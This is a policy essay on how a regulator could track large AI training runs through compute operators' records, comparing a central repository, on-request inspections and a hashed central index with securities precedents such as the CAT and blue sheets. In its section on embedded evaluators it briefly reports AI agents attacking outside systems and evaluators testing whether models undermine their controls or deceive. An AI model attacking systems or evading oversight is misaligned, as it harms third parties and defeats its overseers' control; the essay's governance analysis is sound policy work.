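If the four operators filed their records when the jobs started, the records would show on the first day that one customer had reserved enough chips to reach the limit in 90 days.

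Central records are less necessary than the example suggests, because an operator can also check how fast a customer is computing. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on operations per second so low that anyone staying below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. At three years, the limit for a run of 10^26 FLOP is about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, or some 2,600 of the chips in the example. Each of the four operators is supplying three times that many, so each could flag the customer without seeing the others' records. To stay below the limit and still finish in 90 days, the developer would need 13 operators, and Seferis and Fist think fewer than ten could host such work.

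Larger runs are harder to hide in any case. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a run ten times the limit would have to be split among more than ten companies to keep each part below the limit.

A single operator can't tell the split run from an honest one. A customer that trains a model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days has nothing to report, but to Operator A its job looks the same as the split run. The regulator can distinguish the two cases only by looking at the customer's total compute across operators.

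Even the total isn't proof, since C-900 might have trained four unrelated models. Seferis and Fist's method handles some of these cases by adding up simultaneous jobs only if they exchange a lot of data. To apply it, the regulator would need figures on data traffic, which the record in the table above doesn't include. The regulator could add a field for them or ask the four operators after noticing the total.

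Operators could instead compare records among themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform like those banks use to share signs of fraud, and the 2025 Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests a government program for sharing information between cloud companies. But the companies are competitors, and *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that exchanging details about their clients could raise antitrust problems. If they reported to a regulator, they would not have to show each other their customer lists.

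### What shell companies would still hide

The developer's obvious response is to set up four companies and have each rent from a different operator. If the codes were made from taxpayer numbers, like the CAT's, each company would have a different one. Adding up jobs by code would then not combine the four companies' totals, and the regulator would see four customers, each well below the limit.

It could look for other similarities. Four companies that rent the same number of the same chips from March 1 to May 30 would stand out, although the developer could easily vary the dates and numbers.

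If the four parts run at the same time, data traffic is harder to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a 90-day run would synchronize about 3,400 times. A full copy of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so each site would send nearly 7,000 terabytes over the run. The developer could compress the updates or send them less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication by a factor of about 500, but those experiments used only four servers with eight chips each. They acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train large models in parts that hardly communicate.

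If the parts run one after another, the companies transfer the model only three times, six terabytes in total, which nobody would notice. But to finish in 90 days, each company would have to use all 32,000 chips for about three weeks, which is so far above the speed limit that any operator could flag it. The developer can avoid this only by using fewer chips and taking much longer.

A lower reporting threshold also makes shell companies less practical. If operators had to report every customer that used 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to split a 10^26 FLOP run across at least 100 companies to keep it entirely out of the repository.

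The more direct solution is to base the code on whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that chip sellers collect this information for high-risk customers, along with the names of top executives and major shareholders, and screen it with automated services. The paper rates these checks as only moderately effective, because the services depend on company records that may be incomplete and a sophisticated buyer can get around them. A central repository would have the same weakness. It can combine a customer's records if operators have identified the customer correctly, but it can't reveal who controls a well-made front company.

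### Routine searches and investigations after an incident

Once the records are in one place and one format, the regulator can search them regularly with little extra effort. Every week it could list the customers whose total for the past year had passed half the legal limit, or the operators whose jobs accounted for an unusually small share of their chips. If the regulator had to request the records instead, each of these searches would mean writing to every operator and converting the answers into a common format, which is the problem the SEC had with its older audit trails.

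Speed would matter most after an incident. Investigators might find a copy of an unknown model on a server used to attack hospitals, and estimate from its size and abilities that it took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The regulator could then search the repository for every customer that had used that much compute for training in the previous two years, and ask the operators for the names behind a short list of codes. *Governing Through the Cloud* would have regulators go to the cloud companies once there was credible evidence that someone had trained a sophisticated model. That works if the companies still have the records and the regulator knows which companies to ask. Because there are so few job records, a central repository could also keep them for much longer than the three years after which the SROs may delete CAT data.

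*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that reporting could also help regulators find out who is running a harmful model and have the cloud company shut it down immediately. A repository of large jobs would be less useful for that, because running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. A copy that used eight of the chips in the example continuously for a year would use about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the lower threshold, so it would not appear in the repository. To find it, the regulator would have to lower the threshold until the repository covered many ordinary customers, or trace the attack back to the operator by other means, such as internet addresses.

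## The case for records kept by operators and inspected on request

A regulator with a central repository that identifies customers by code would still have to ask operators for the names of the customers. It could ask for everything else at the same time, since operators already keep the logs and only a few run jobs large enough to concern the regulator. US securities regulators relied on requests for decades, and they still use them to find out who placed a trade.

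### What broker-dealers must keep

Section 17(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires broker-dealers to make and keep whatever records the SEC prescribes, and to hand them over. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must make, including a daily record of purchases and sales and a ticket for each order. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them, generally six years for the daily records and three for the tickets. Section 17(b) lets the SEC examine the records at any time.

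The SEC's *Final Rule Amendments to Books and Records Requirements for Brokers and Dealers* (2001) extended these duties, requiring firms to keep more records on matters such as customer complaints and supervisory procedures. It also required firms to keep certain records at the office those records concerned, or to produce them there promptly.

A regulator can inspect records on request only if the firm still has them. Compute operators can generally delete old scheduler logs whenever they like, so a law based on inspection would first have to specify what they must record and how long they must keep it.

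### How a blue sheet request works

The SEC (2001) described the procedure when it adopted Rule 17a-25, which made answering the agency's requests electronically a federal requirement. The exchanges and FINRA's predecessor had imposed similar rules on their members in 1988 and 1989.

1. SEC staff choose a security and a period to review.
2. They write to the clearing firms most active in that security. (A clearing firm settles trades, often for smaller broker-dealers as well as for itself.)
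3. Each firm's software searches its accounts for anyone who bought or sold the security in that period and copies the results into the standard format.
4. The firm sends the file electronically. The staff ask for it within ten business days.

The rule specifies what the file must contain:

| Type of trade | What the firm supplies |
|---|---|
| Any trade | Its own code, the code of the firm on the other side, the security, date, quantity, price, account number, and the exchange or market |
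| Trade for a customer | Also the customer's name, address, tax number and related account details |
| Trade for another firm's customer | Also whether the other firm acted for itself or as an agent |
| Any of these, if SEC staff ask | Markers for three kinds of arrangement that can make one trade look like two, or hide who was behind it |

The markers were new in 2001. A large investor often sends orders through several broker-dealers, which pass the completed trades to a single "prime broker" that keeps the master account. Both the prime broker and the firm that made the trade could report it, so the SEC thought it might have counted some trades twice.

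Rule 17a-25 didn't require firms to keep any new records, because they already kept the information under Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4. The SEC expected fewer than 100 firms to need new software for the markers. Requests went almost entirely to active clearing firms, and thousands of smaller broker-dealers never received one. The SEC also judged that the blue sheets had worked well for investigating one or two securities over a short period, but not for reconstructing trading across the whole market.

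### How regulators know whom to ask

A blue sheet request starts with a security, so it is an awkward way to follow a particular trader. Congress authorized a separate system for large traders in 1990. In 2001 the SEC still thought better blue sheets would be cheaper and more efficient, but in 2011 it adopted a large-trader rule, Rule 13h-1.

The rule applies to anyone whose trades in exchange-listed stocks and options reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. Such a trader must register with the SEC and list the broker-dealers where it has accounts. The SEC assigns it an identification number, which it gives to each broker-dealer. The broker-dealers attach the number to their records of its trades and must have those records ready by the next morning in case the SEC asks for them. They must also keep track of customers who appear to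 be large traders but haven't registered.

A compute version would answer part of the argument for a central repository, which is that a regulator can't request records it doesn't know about. Any developer that used more than, say, 10^24 FLOP in a year would register, list its operators and give them its registration number. In the earlier example of a run split among four operators, each would see the developer pass 10^24 FLOP in less than four days. An operator that hadn't received the number by then would have to report the customer, and the regulator could ask all four operators for their totals.

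The register would be a small central database listing large customers instead of their jobs. It would have the same problem with shell companies as a central repository, since each shell company could register separately.

### Why requests might suit compute better than trading

About 3,300 broker-dealers are registered with the SEC, and the agency's April 2026 concept release listed 26 exchanges. No US agency appears to publish a count of frontier compute operators, but Seferis and Fist forecast fewer than ten hosts for the largest training runs, which gives a rough idea of the number. Monthly visits to ten operators would mean 120 inspections a year, which a small office could handle. Having so few operators would also make central reporting cheaper, so it isn't a reason to reject a repository. But one of the main reasons for building the CAT, that regulators could not easily assemble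 records from so many firms and markets, applies less to compute.

Inspectors can also ask about things that a standard form leaves out. The proposed version of Rule 17a-25 would have required firms to name each customer's employer. The SEC thought the employer's name would be extremely useful in insider-trading cases, but many firms couldn't easily retrieve it from their blue sheet systems. The SEC dropped the requirement because its staff could ask for the name in follow-up inquiries.

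This kind of context may matter more for compute than for securities trading. Suppose a job on 8,000 chips stops after three weeks and another starts the next day. The first run may have failed, or the customer may have moved a partly trained model somewhere else. The job record would look the same in both cases, but an inspector could ask the engineers what happened and read the error logs and support messages from that day.

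Operators could also keep records in whatever form suited their machines. Rule 17a-25 leaves the details of the format to the SRO that oversees each firm, so the format can change without a new federal rule (FindLaw, *Electronic submission of securities transaction information by exchange members, brokers, and dealers*). Compute records would need this flexibility, because a new type of chip or a new way of dividing up a training run can make old measurements misleading. However, inspectors would have to make sense of a different set of logs at every operator. That is manageable with ten operators, although comparing their logs would take longer.

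Leaving the records with operators also avoids creating a single database that shows when every developer started its next model and how many chips it used. AI companies guard this information closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't publish because it is commercially sensitive. An inspector could read such figures on the operator's premises and take away only a conclusion.

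Finally, a law could require each request to name the customer or dates it covers and state its purpose. A court or an inspector general could later check whether the regulator had kept to that purpose. Searches of a central store would be harder to check because no operator would see them. But an operator could also infer from a specific request what the regulator is interested in, and an operator helping its customer could warn that customer. To hide what it is interested in, the regulator could make some requests broader than it needed or choose some at random, but it would then collect more data.

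### Inspectors inside AI companies

In 2026, a few AI companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. The first large program was at Anthropic, which announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

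In their first large assessment, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

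METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not much of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

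These terms were better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it didn't redact anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company has no veto under the October arrangement.

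OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR's at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results), and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

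The other two groups have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.

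| Evaluators | What they may see | What they may publish | What the company may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, including training compute; staff in interviews | Conclusions about risk, and how redactions affected them | Publication of non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports on methods, findings and limits | Publication of confidential details; formal confirmation of what employees said |
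| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one internal one; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Findings on released models only | Further access; publication of non-public information; individual evaluators |

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

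OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but several researchers said the company's new safety program fell short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the program's four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

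All these arrangements are voluntary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to require something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that evaluators check whether companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. The essay compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators station inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development.

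None of these programs audits compute logs. METR used Anthropic's training-compute data to study the pace of research, not to check whether the company's job records account for all its chips. The evaluators also work with developers, who may not own the data centers they use. An inspector who wanted the scheduler's original log for a rented cluster would have to request it from the cloud company.

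The programs are still useful precedents because they show that outsiders can examine sensitive material without taking it away, and that it matters to be present during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. It argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. Similarly, an inspector who visits during a training run can compare the log with the machines actually running, which is impossible six months later.

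Compute may even be easier to audit than safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies on loss of control, because they don't make standardized claims about the risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This argument applies less to job records, because an inspector can check a statement that 8,040 chips ran from March 1 to May 30 against other evidence.

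### When the operator controls the evidence

The main objection is that operators would be supplying the evidence against themselves or their customers. The securities industry offers an example in Bernard Madoff, who pleaded guilty in 2009 to one of the largest investment frauds in history. He had chaired the industry committee that sent one of the two comment letters on Rule 17a-25, and his firm had given SEC examiners fabricated trading records. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had looked into Madoff's business several times without properly checking the supposed trades with an independent party.

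A compute law could make this kind of deception harder in three ways. The first is a duty to retain original records. Broker-dealers that store records electronically must either use a format nobody can overwrite or keep a history of every change and deletion. Operators could do the same with scheduler logs. They could also regularly send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents.

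Penalties for missing records also have to be large enough to matter. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms a total of more than $1.1 billion because their employees had discussed business on personal phones and the firms hadn't kept the messages. The SEC didn't have to prove that any of the missing messages concealed a fraud. The same approach would help with compute, since a regulator can't easily show what a deleted log contained.

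The size of the fine matters because hiding a large run could be profitable. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, an operator that hosted all of it would earn about $138 million. A fine of $1 million a day, the maximum in the proposed Data Center Oversight Act, would come to $90 million over the 90 days. Even if the regulator was certain to catch it, the operator would keep about $48 million before its other costs.

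Unannounced inspections would give an operator less time to prepare. Suppose inspectors visit each operator at random times, on average four times a year. The chance of at least one visit to a particular operator during a 90-day run is:

1 − e^(−4 × 90/365) ≈ 63%

If four operators host the run, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is about 98%. But a visit would reveal that the run was split only if the inspector also learned about the other three operators, for example from a large-customer register.

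Surprise visits could also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. A compute regulator might therefore need a warrant, which would add paperwork. A judge can issue one without telling the company in advance, so the visit could still be a surprise. Under an earlier ruling on workplace inspections, the judge can rely on a neutral inspection schedule and doesn't need evidence against that particular company.

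These measures work best against an operator that keeps honest records and later wants to change them, and much less well against one that enters false information from the start. If a company trains a model in its own data center and labels the job as routine customer service, the retained log will preserve the false label. An inspector would then need enough technical skill to recognize the training run from chip activity, network traffic or interviews. Inspectors also can't examine a data center that the regulator doesn't know about, or one in a country that won't let them in.

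## The case for a central index with the details left at the operator

An inspector who finds a quarter of a split training run needs a way to find the other three quarters. A regulator can make this possible without holding every operator's log. It would keep an index of how much computing each customer code had used at each operator, and a cryptographic fingerprint of each operator's records so that it could detect later changes. The operators would keep everything else, including the customers' names. The CAT has moved close to this arrangement since 2020, although the original plan was to store everything in one place.

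### What the CAT still holds

Between 2020 and January 2026, the SEC let the SROs remove tax numbers, and later names and addresses, from the CAT because of concerns about privacy and hacking. The order records stayed in the CAT under the account and customer codes (FDIDs and CCIDs), and the broker-dealers kept the names.

The codes are useful even without names. FINRA (2026) told the SEC in a June letter that it had found problematic trading through accounts at different broker-dealers that only the CCID linked in the audit trail. In other cases, accounts looked suspicious individually, but the CCID put their trading in context and FINRA could close the matter without contacting the firms.

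When regulators need a name, they still rely on blue sheets or manual requests. Blue sheets work poorly with the CAT because their standard format has no field for the FDID.

### Two designs for a request-and-response system

The proposed replacement is a request-and-response system in which a regulator would send broker-dealers a list of FDIDs and get back the corresponding names. The SEC's concept release describes two versions. One comes from the Financial Information Forum (FIF), whose members include broker-dealers, exchanges and technology vendors. The other comes from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade group for broker-dealers and investment banks.

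| | FIF's version | SIFMA's version |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | FINRA | FINRA CAT, as part of the CAT |
| What the regulator sends | FDIDs | An FDID and the trade dates |
| How the answer travels | Through FINRA to the regulator that asked | Encrypted, through the CAT's operator |
| Where the answer goes | Into the regulator's own storage, until the investigation ends | Into the CAT's secure environment, where the regulator analyzes it |

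Both groups want to reuse the systems that broker-dealers built to send customer details to the CAT before the SEC dropped that requirement.

The main difference is whether names should go back into the system that holds the trades. FINRA thinks they should not, and wants the new system to run alongside the CAT so that identities stay separate from trading data except in specific investigations. The SROs would coordinate its use through the Intermarket Surveillance Group, as they already do for blue sheets.

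SIFMA (2026) still prefers to keep the system within the CAT. If the system is outside the CAT, SIFMA wants FINRA or FINRA CAT to run it under a contract with the SEC, and wants every regulator to use it so that firms don't have to process different requests by hand. SIFMA also argues that separate requests for particular investigations are safer than the CAT's former customer database, which collected all customers' details in one place.

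FIF's version would leave copies of customers' details with each regulator that requested them, and the SEC would have to make sure 29 SROs deleted them on time. SIFMA's version would avoid that, but the CAT would again hold some identities, at least temporarily. Copies would be less of a problem for a compute regulator because it would probably be the only body sending requests.

### A query from start to finish

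The customer in the earlier example has account F-123 at Broker A and account K-88 at Broker C. Suppose F-123 bought shares in a company two days before it announced a takeover. An investigation would go roughly like this:

1. The investigator searches the CAT for accounts that bought the shares that week and finds F-123.
2. The investigator looks up the CCID for F-123, and then every other FDID with the same CCID. One of them is K-88, which bought options on the same company.
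3. The investigator enters F-123 and the trade date in a request to Broker A, and K-88 and its trade date in a request to Broker C. The CCID stays with the regulator, since broker-dealers have no access to it.
4. Each broker-dealer looks up the account and returns the customer's details.
5. The investigator attaches the details to the trades already in the CAT.

With a blue sheet, firms would instead hand over the details of everyone who had traded the shares, including many customers nobody suspected, and the investigator would still have to work out that two of the accounts belonged to one person. The new system would disclose only the identities behind accounts the investigator had already selected. Broker A would learn that a regulator was interested in F-123, but not that Broker C had also received a request.

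### What exists by late 2026

FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, suggested such a system in January 2025, and the SEC later urged the SROs to work on it with the industry. In its June 2026 letter, FINRA was still considering how to develop one. It had begun discussing the idea with broker-dealers and planned to ask them soon about the design. Nobody appears to have announced a working system by early December.

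In April the SEC was also still asking basic questions about the system, such as whether broker-dealers could automate their answers, how long they should have to reply, and whether it should cover bonds, which are in the blue sheets but not in the CAT. Old trades are another gap, because the SROs may now delete trade records after three years, and a list of FDIDs is of little use without them. SIFMA wants the SEC to pause the deletions for a study of whether they would prolong the use of the blue sheets.

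The SEC's November proposal to take over the CAT complicates the choice between the two versions, because the SEC would presumably also take over any request system built into the CAT. The public has until January 25, 2027 to comment, according to Legis1.

The CAT therefore has a working central index but still depends on the old system for names. A compute regulator could avoid this by requiring operators to set up the request channel before they send anything to the index.

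### An index of compute

Every day, each operator would send the regulator one line for each large customer and one fingerprint of its full job log.

| Sent to the index | Kept by the operator |
|---|---|
| Customer code | Name, address, payment details and owners |
| Customer's chip-hours and estimated FLOP for the day | Separate job records, including those of small customers |
| Number of records in the log, and its fingerprint | The log itself |
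| Total chip-hours for all customers | Telemetry, error logs and support messages |

In the earlier example, customer C-900 splits a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among four operators. Each operator would report about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day for C-900, and the regulator would see a combined 1.1 × 10^24. After 45 days the index would show that C-900 had used half the limit. The regulator could then ask the four operators who C-900 was and what the jobs were.

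If operators kept the details and the regulator held only a central index, the regulator would have less data that a thief or a rival would want. Saving space isn't a good reason to prefer this design to a central repository, because there are so few large jobs. Daily totals would still show when a developer began a large run and how quickly it was progressing, which is much of what AI companies want to hide. Monthly totals would reveal less, but a 90-day run could be a third finished before the regulator saw any of it.

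An index is also harder to search. A regulator with full records could look for jobs that used the same number of chips and started on the same day. With an index, it can search only the fields it decided to collect. It could add fields later, but for jobs that had already finished, it would have to ask the operators for their old logs. The fingerprint matters most in that case, because the regulator would be relying on records that the operator had held for months.

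### How a fingerprint fixes a log

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a hash function calculates from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one.

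An operator could hash its whole log for the day and send the regulator the result. If the operator later changed even one digit, the log would no longer match the hash. The hash is a cryptographic commitment, which ties the operator to the log's contents without revealing them. But to prove that a single record was in the log, the operator would have to hand over the entire log for the regulator to hash again.

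A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this problem by hashing the records in pairs. For a log of four records, R1 to R4, the operator calculates:

- h1 = H(R1), h2 = H(R2), h3 = H(R3) and h4 = H(R4)
- h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

H is the hash function, and H(h1, h2) is the hash of h1 and h2 joined. The operator sends the regulator only the root.

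Suppose the regulator later asks for R3. The operator supplies R3 along with h4 and h12. The regulator hashes R3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with that to get a root. If this matches the root it received on the day, the regulator knows that R3 was in the log then and hasn't changed since, without having seen the other three records.

A log with a million records works the same way. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so it takes 20 levels to get down to a single root (2^20 is 1,048,576). The proof for one record contains one hash from each level, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. If each record takes 500 bytes, the full log is 500 megabytes. A log a thousand times larger would need ten more hashes per proof. The regulator could keep the daily roots forever, since a year of them from one operator comes to less than 12 kilobytes.

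Short records need extra protection because someone could guess their contents. Markets Media's *Senate Still Frets About CAT Privacy* reports that Senator Michael Crapo asked whether someone could reverse-engineer the CAT's customer codes (CCIDs). A nine-digit tax number has only a billion possible values, so anyone who could run both conversions could try them all. Similarly, someone who had the hash of a job record and knew most of its contents could try every possible start date until the hash matched. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and discloses that number only with the record.

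A root can't restore a log that the operator has deleted. The regulator could request random records to test whether operators were keeping their logs. If an operator had lost 1% of its records, a request for 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing record (1 − 0.99^300).

A root also does not show that a record was true when the operator made it, but the operator could not later claim to have recorded something else. If an inspector found the partly trained model, the regulator could prove what the operator had recorded and on what day, which would help it impose a penalty.

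### The precedent on the web

Web browsers have relied on Merkle trees for years through a system called Certificate Transparency. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google that someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates, each built as a Merkle tree. Anyone can check that a log contains a particular certificate and that its operator has never changed or removed an entry.

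The logs soon proved useful. In 2015 Google found certificates in them for google.com that the security company Symantec had issued without its permission.

Errors in the system are also hard to repair. In 2021 one wrong bit in a log run by DigiCert left an entry that no longer matched the tree. DigiCert couldn't repair it without finding different data with the same hash, so it had to stop using the log for new certificates. Compute operators would make mistakes too, and instead of editing a record they would need to add a new one that referred to it, as broker-dealers do when they correct a CAT report.

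Certificate Transparency has two advantages that compute records would lack. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that don't come with receipts from the logs, so an unlogged certificate is almost useless, but AI chips run a job whether or not anyone has logged it. Website owners can also search the public logs for false certificates, while operators' job logs would be private.

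### Finding jobs that operators leave out

A Merkle tree covers only the records the operator puts into it, so the regulator needs evidence from outside the log to find missing jobs.

It could start with the chip inventory. In the earlier example, an operator's records accounted for 60 million chip-hours over 90 days and left 26.4 million unexplained. One of the four parts of C-900's run would take about 17.3 million, so it would fit in that gap, and the operator could say that those chips had been idle.

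Electricity use can test that explanation. Suppose a chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. The site's expected use over the 90 days is then:

| What the unrecorded chips were doing | Electricity used |
|---|---|
| All 26.4 million chip-hours were idle | 94.6 gigawatt-hours |
| 17.3 million were busy with a hidden job | 111.8 gigawatt-hours |

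The hidden job raises total electricity use by 18%, which a regulator could see on the meter. A job of 10^24 FLOP on 320 chips would raise it by only 0.7%, and hot weather could cause the same increase by making the cooling system work harder. Electricity data is therefore good for finding large omissions but not small ones. It also can't expose a false label, because the chips use the same power however the job is labeled in the log.

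The regulator can also compare the index with what customers report. If C-900 had to declare its training run and reported 10^26 FLOP, but the index showed only 7.5 × 10^25, one operator would probably have left out its part. Operators could also attach a 640-byte proof to each invoice so that customers could check that their jobs were in the log. An operator could then understate its business only by leaving out customers who had agreed to keep quiet.

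None of these reports would help if the operator and the customer were working together, or were the same company. One answer is to have the hardware make its own record. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough information to show inspectors how it had trained the model, and inspectors would check a sample of chips. A job the operator had left out of its log could still leave a snapshot on the chips, but the regulator would have to know where the chips were.

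More recent proposals also use separate equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers programs to protect whistleblowers and monitoring devices attached to the chips, which would not depend on the chip maker's security features. It concluded in 2025 that many of the technologies still needed to be built or thoroughly tested. Whistleblower programs need no new hardware. An engineer who had worked on an unrecorded run could tell the regulator which dates and machines to ask about, and the regulator could then use the root for each of those dates to show that the operator had left the run out of its log.

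## Whether central records reveal what requests miss

No compute regulator has tried a central repository, a system of inspections or an index, so any claim about what each would catch is a prediction. But securities regulators have used both central records and requests for years. Much of the case for the CAT goes back to the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when they had neither the records they needed nor a quick way to get them.

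### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US stock indexes fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered soon after. More than 300 stocks and funds lost over 60% of their price, and some stocks that had just been trading at $30 or more sold for a penny. The SEC's 2012 Federal Register release adopting Rule 613 describes the investigation that followed.

Within two weeks, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and most swaps, published a preliminary report. The staff described the crash but couldn't determine its cause. Many traders suspected that professional buyers had suddenly withdrawn, leaving nobody to fill other people's sell orders. To check this, SEC economists needed the order books (the lists of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price) for thousands of stocks.

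The CFTC had the easier job because it was studying the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades on a single exchange. By early July its staff had a second-by-second account of how the buyers had disappeared. The SEC's staff had to combine data from many markets. They first tried OATS and the exchanges' own audit trails, but they couldn't remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They eventually combined more than 5.3 billion order-book records from four exchanges. The work took nearly five months, and the result covered an estimated 90% of the day's activity. It showed that buyers had left the futures market before they left the stock market.

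The Fiscal Times quotes Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, as calling it unacceptable that her agency "cannot easily reconstruct trading when there has been a problem". However, an SEC official told Markets Media that the staff had largely prepared the CAT proposal before the crash.

With the CAT, regulators would have had corrected and linked data on the sixth day. They would still have had to analyze it and to get futures data, which the CAT doesn't cover, from the CFTC. The CAT also wouldn't have stopped the crash. Stephen Elston, an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?*, calculated that live monitoring would have given more than a minute's warning of the worst falls in some stocks. FINRA thought that the SEC had "significantly overvalued" real-time reporting and that corrected data was more reliable. The final rule dropped the real-time requirement.

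### What blue sheets cannot show

Blue sheets would have been a poor substitute for the missing order data. They list only completed trades, not orders, quotes, routes or cancellations. In 2012 they gave the date of most trades but not the time. If a broker-dealer had filled an order in pieces, they often gave only the average price and the total. According to the Federal Register, rebuilding one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests, and complete answers could take days or weeks.

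This makes blue sheets almost useless against spoofing, in which a trader places orders with the intention of cancelling them. Suppose a stock is trading at $20.00 and a trader wants to buy 2,000 shares for less. The trader places orders to sell 60,000 shares on three exchanges, priced slightly too high for anyone to accept. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The trader buys 2,000 shares at $19.90, saving $200, and cancels the sell orders. A blue sheet would show only an ordinary purchase of 2,000 shares. The CAT would also show the sell orders and when the trader cancelled them, and the SEC says regulators use it to investigate this kind of manipulation.

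Regulators could detect some spoofing before the CAT because exchanges kept their own records of orders. In September 2010 FINRA fined Trillium Brokerage Services, a New York trading firm, and several of its traders for layering, a form of spoofing that uses several fake orders at once. However, the exchanges' audit trails identified the broker-dealer behind an order but not the customer. A customer who placed the fake orders through one firm and the real one through another would have looked like two unrelated people. Without a common customer code, the SEC wrote in 2012, "no amount of technical sophistication and securities market insight" could produce a search that would detect such schemes.

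Records that combine all of a firm's customers can also hide a manipulator's trading among that of honest customers, or make several honest customers look like one manipulator.

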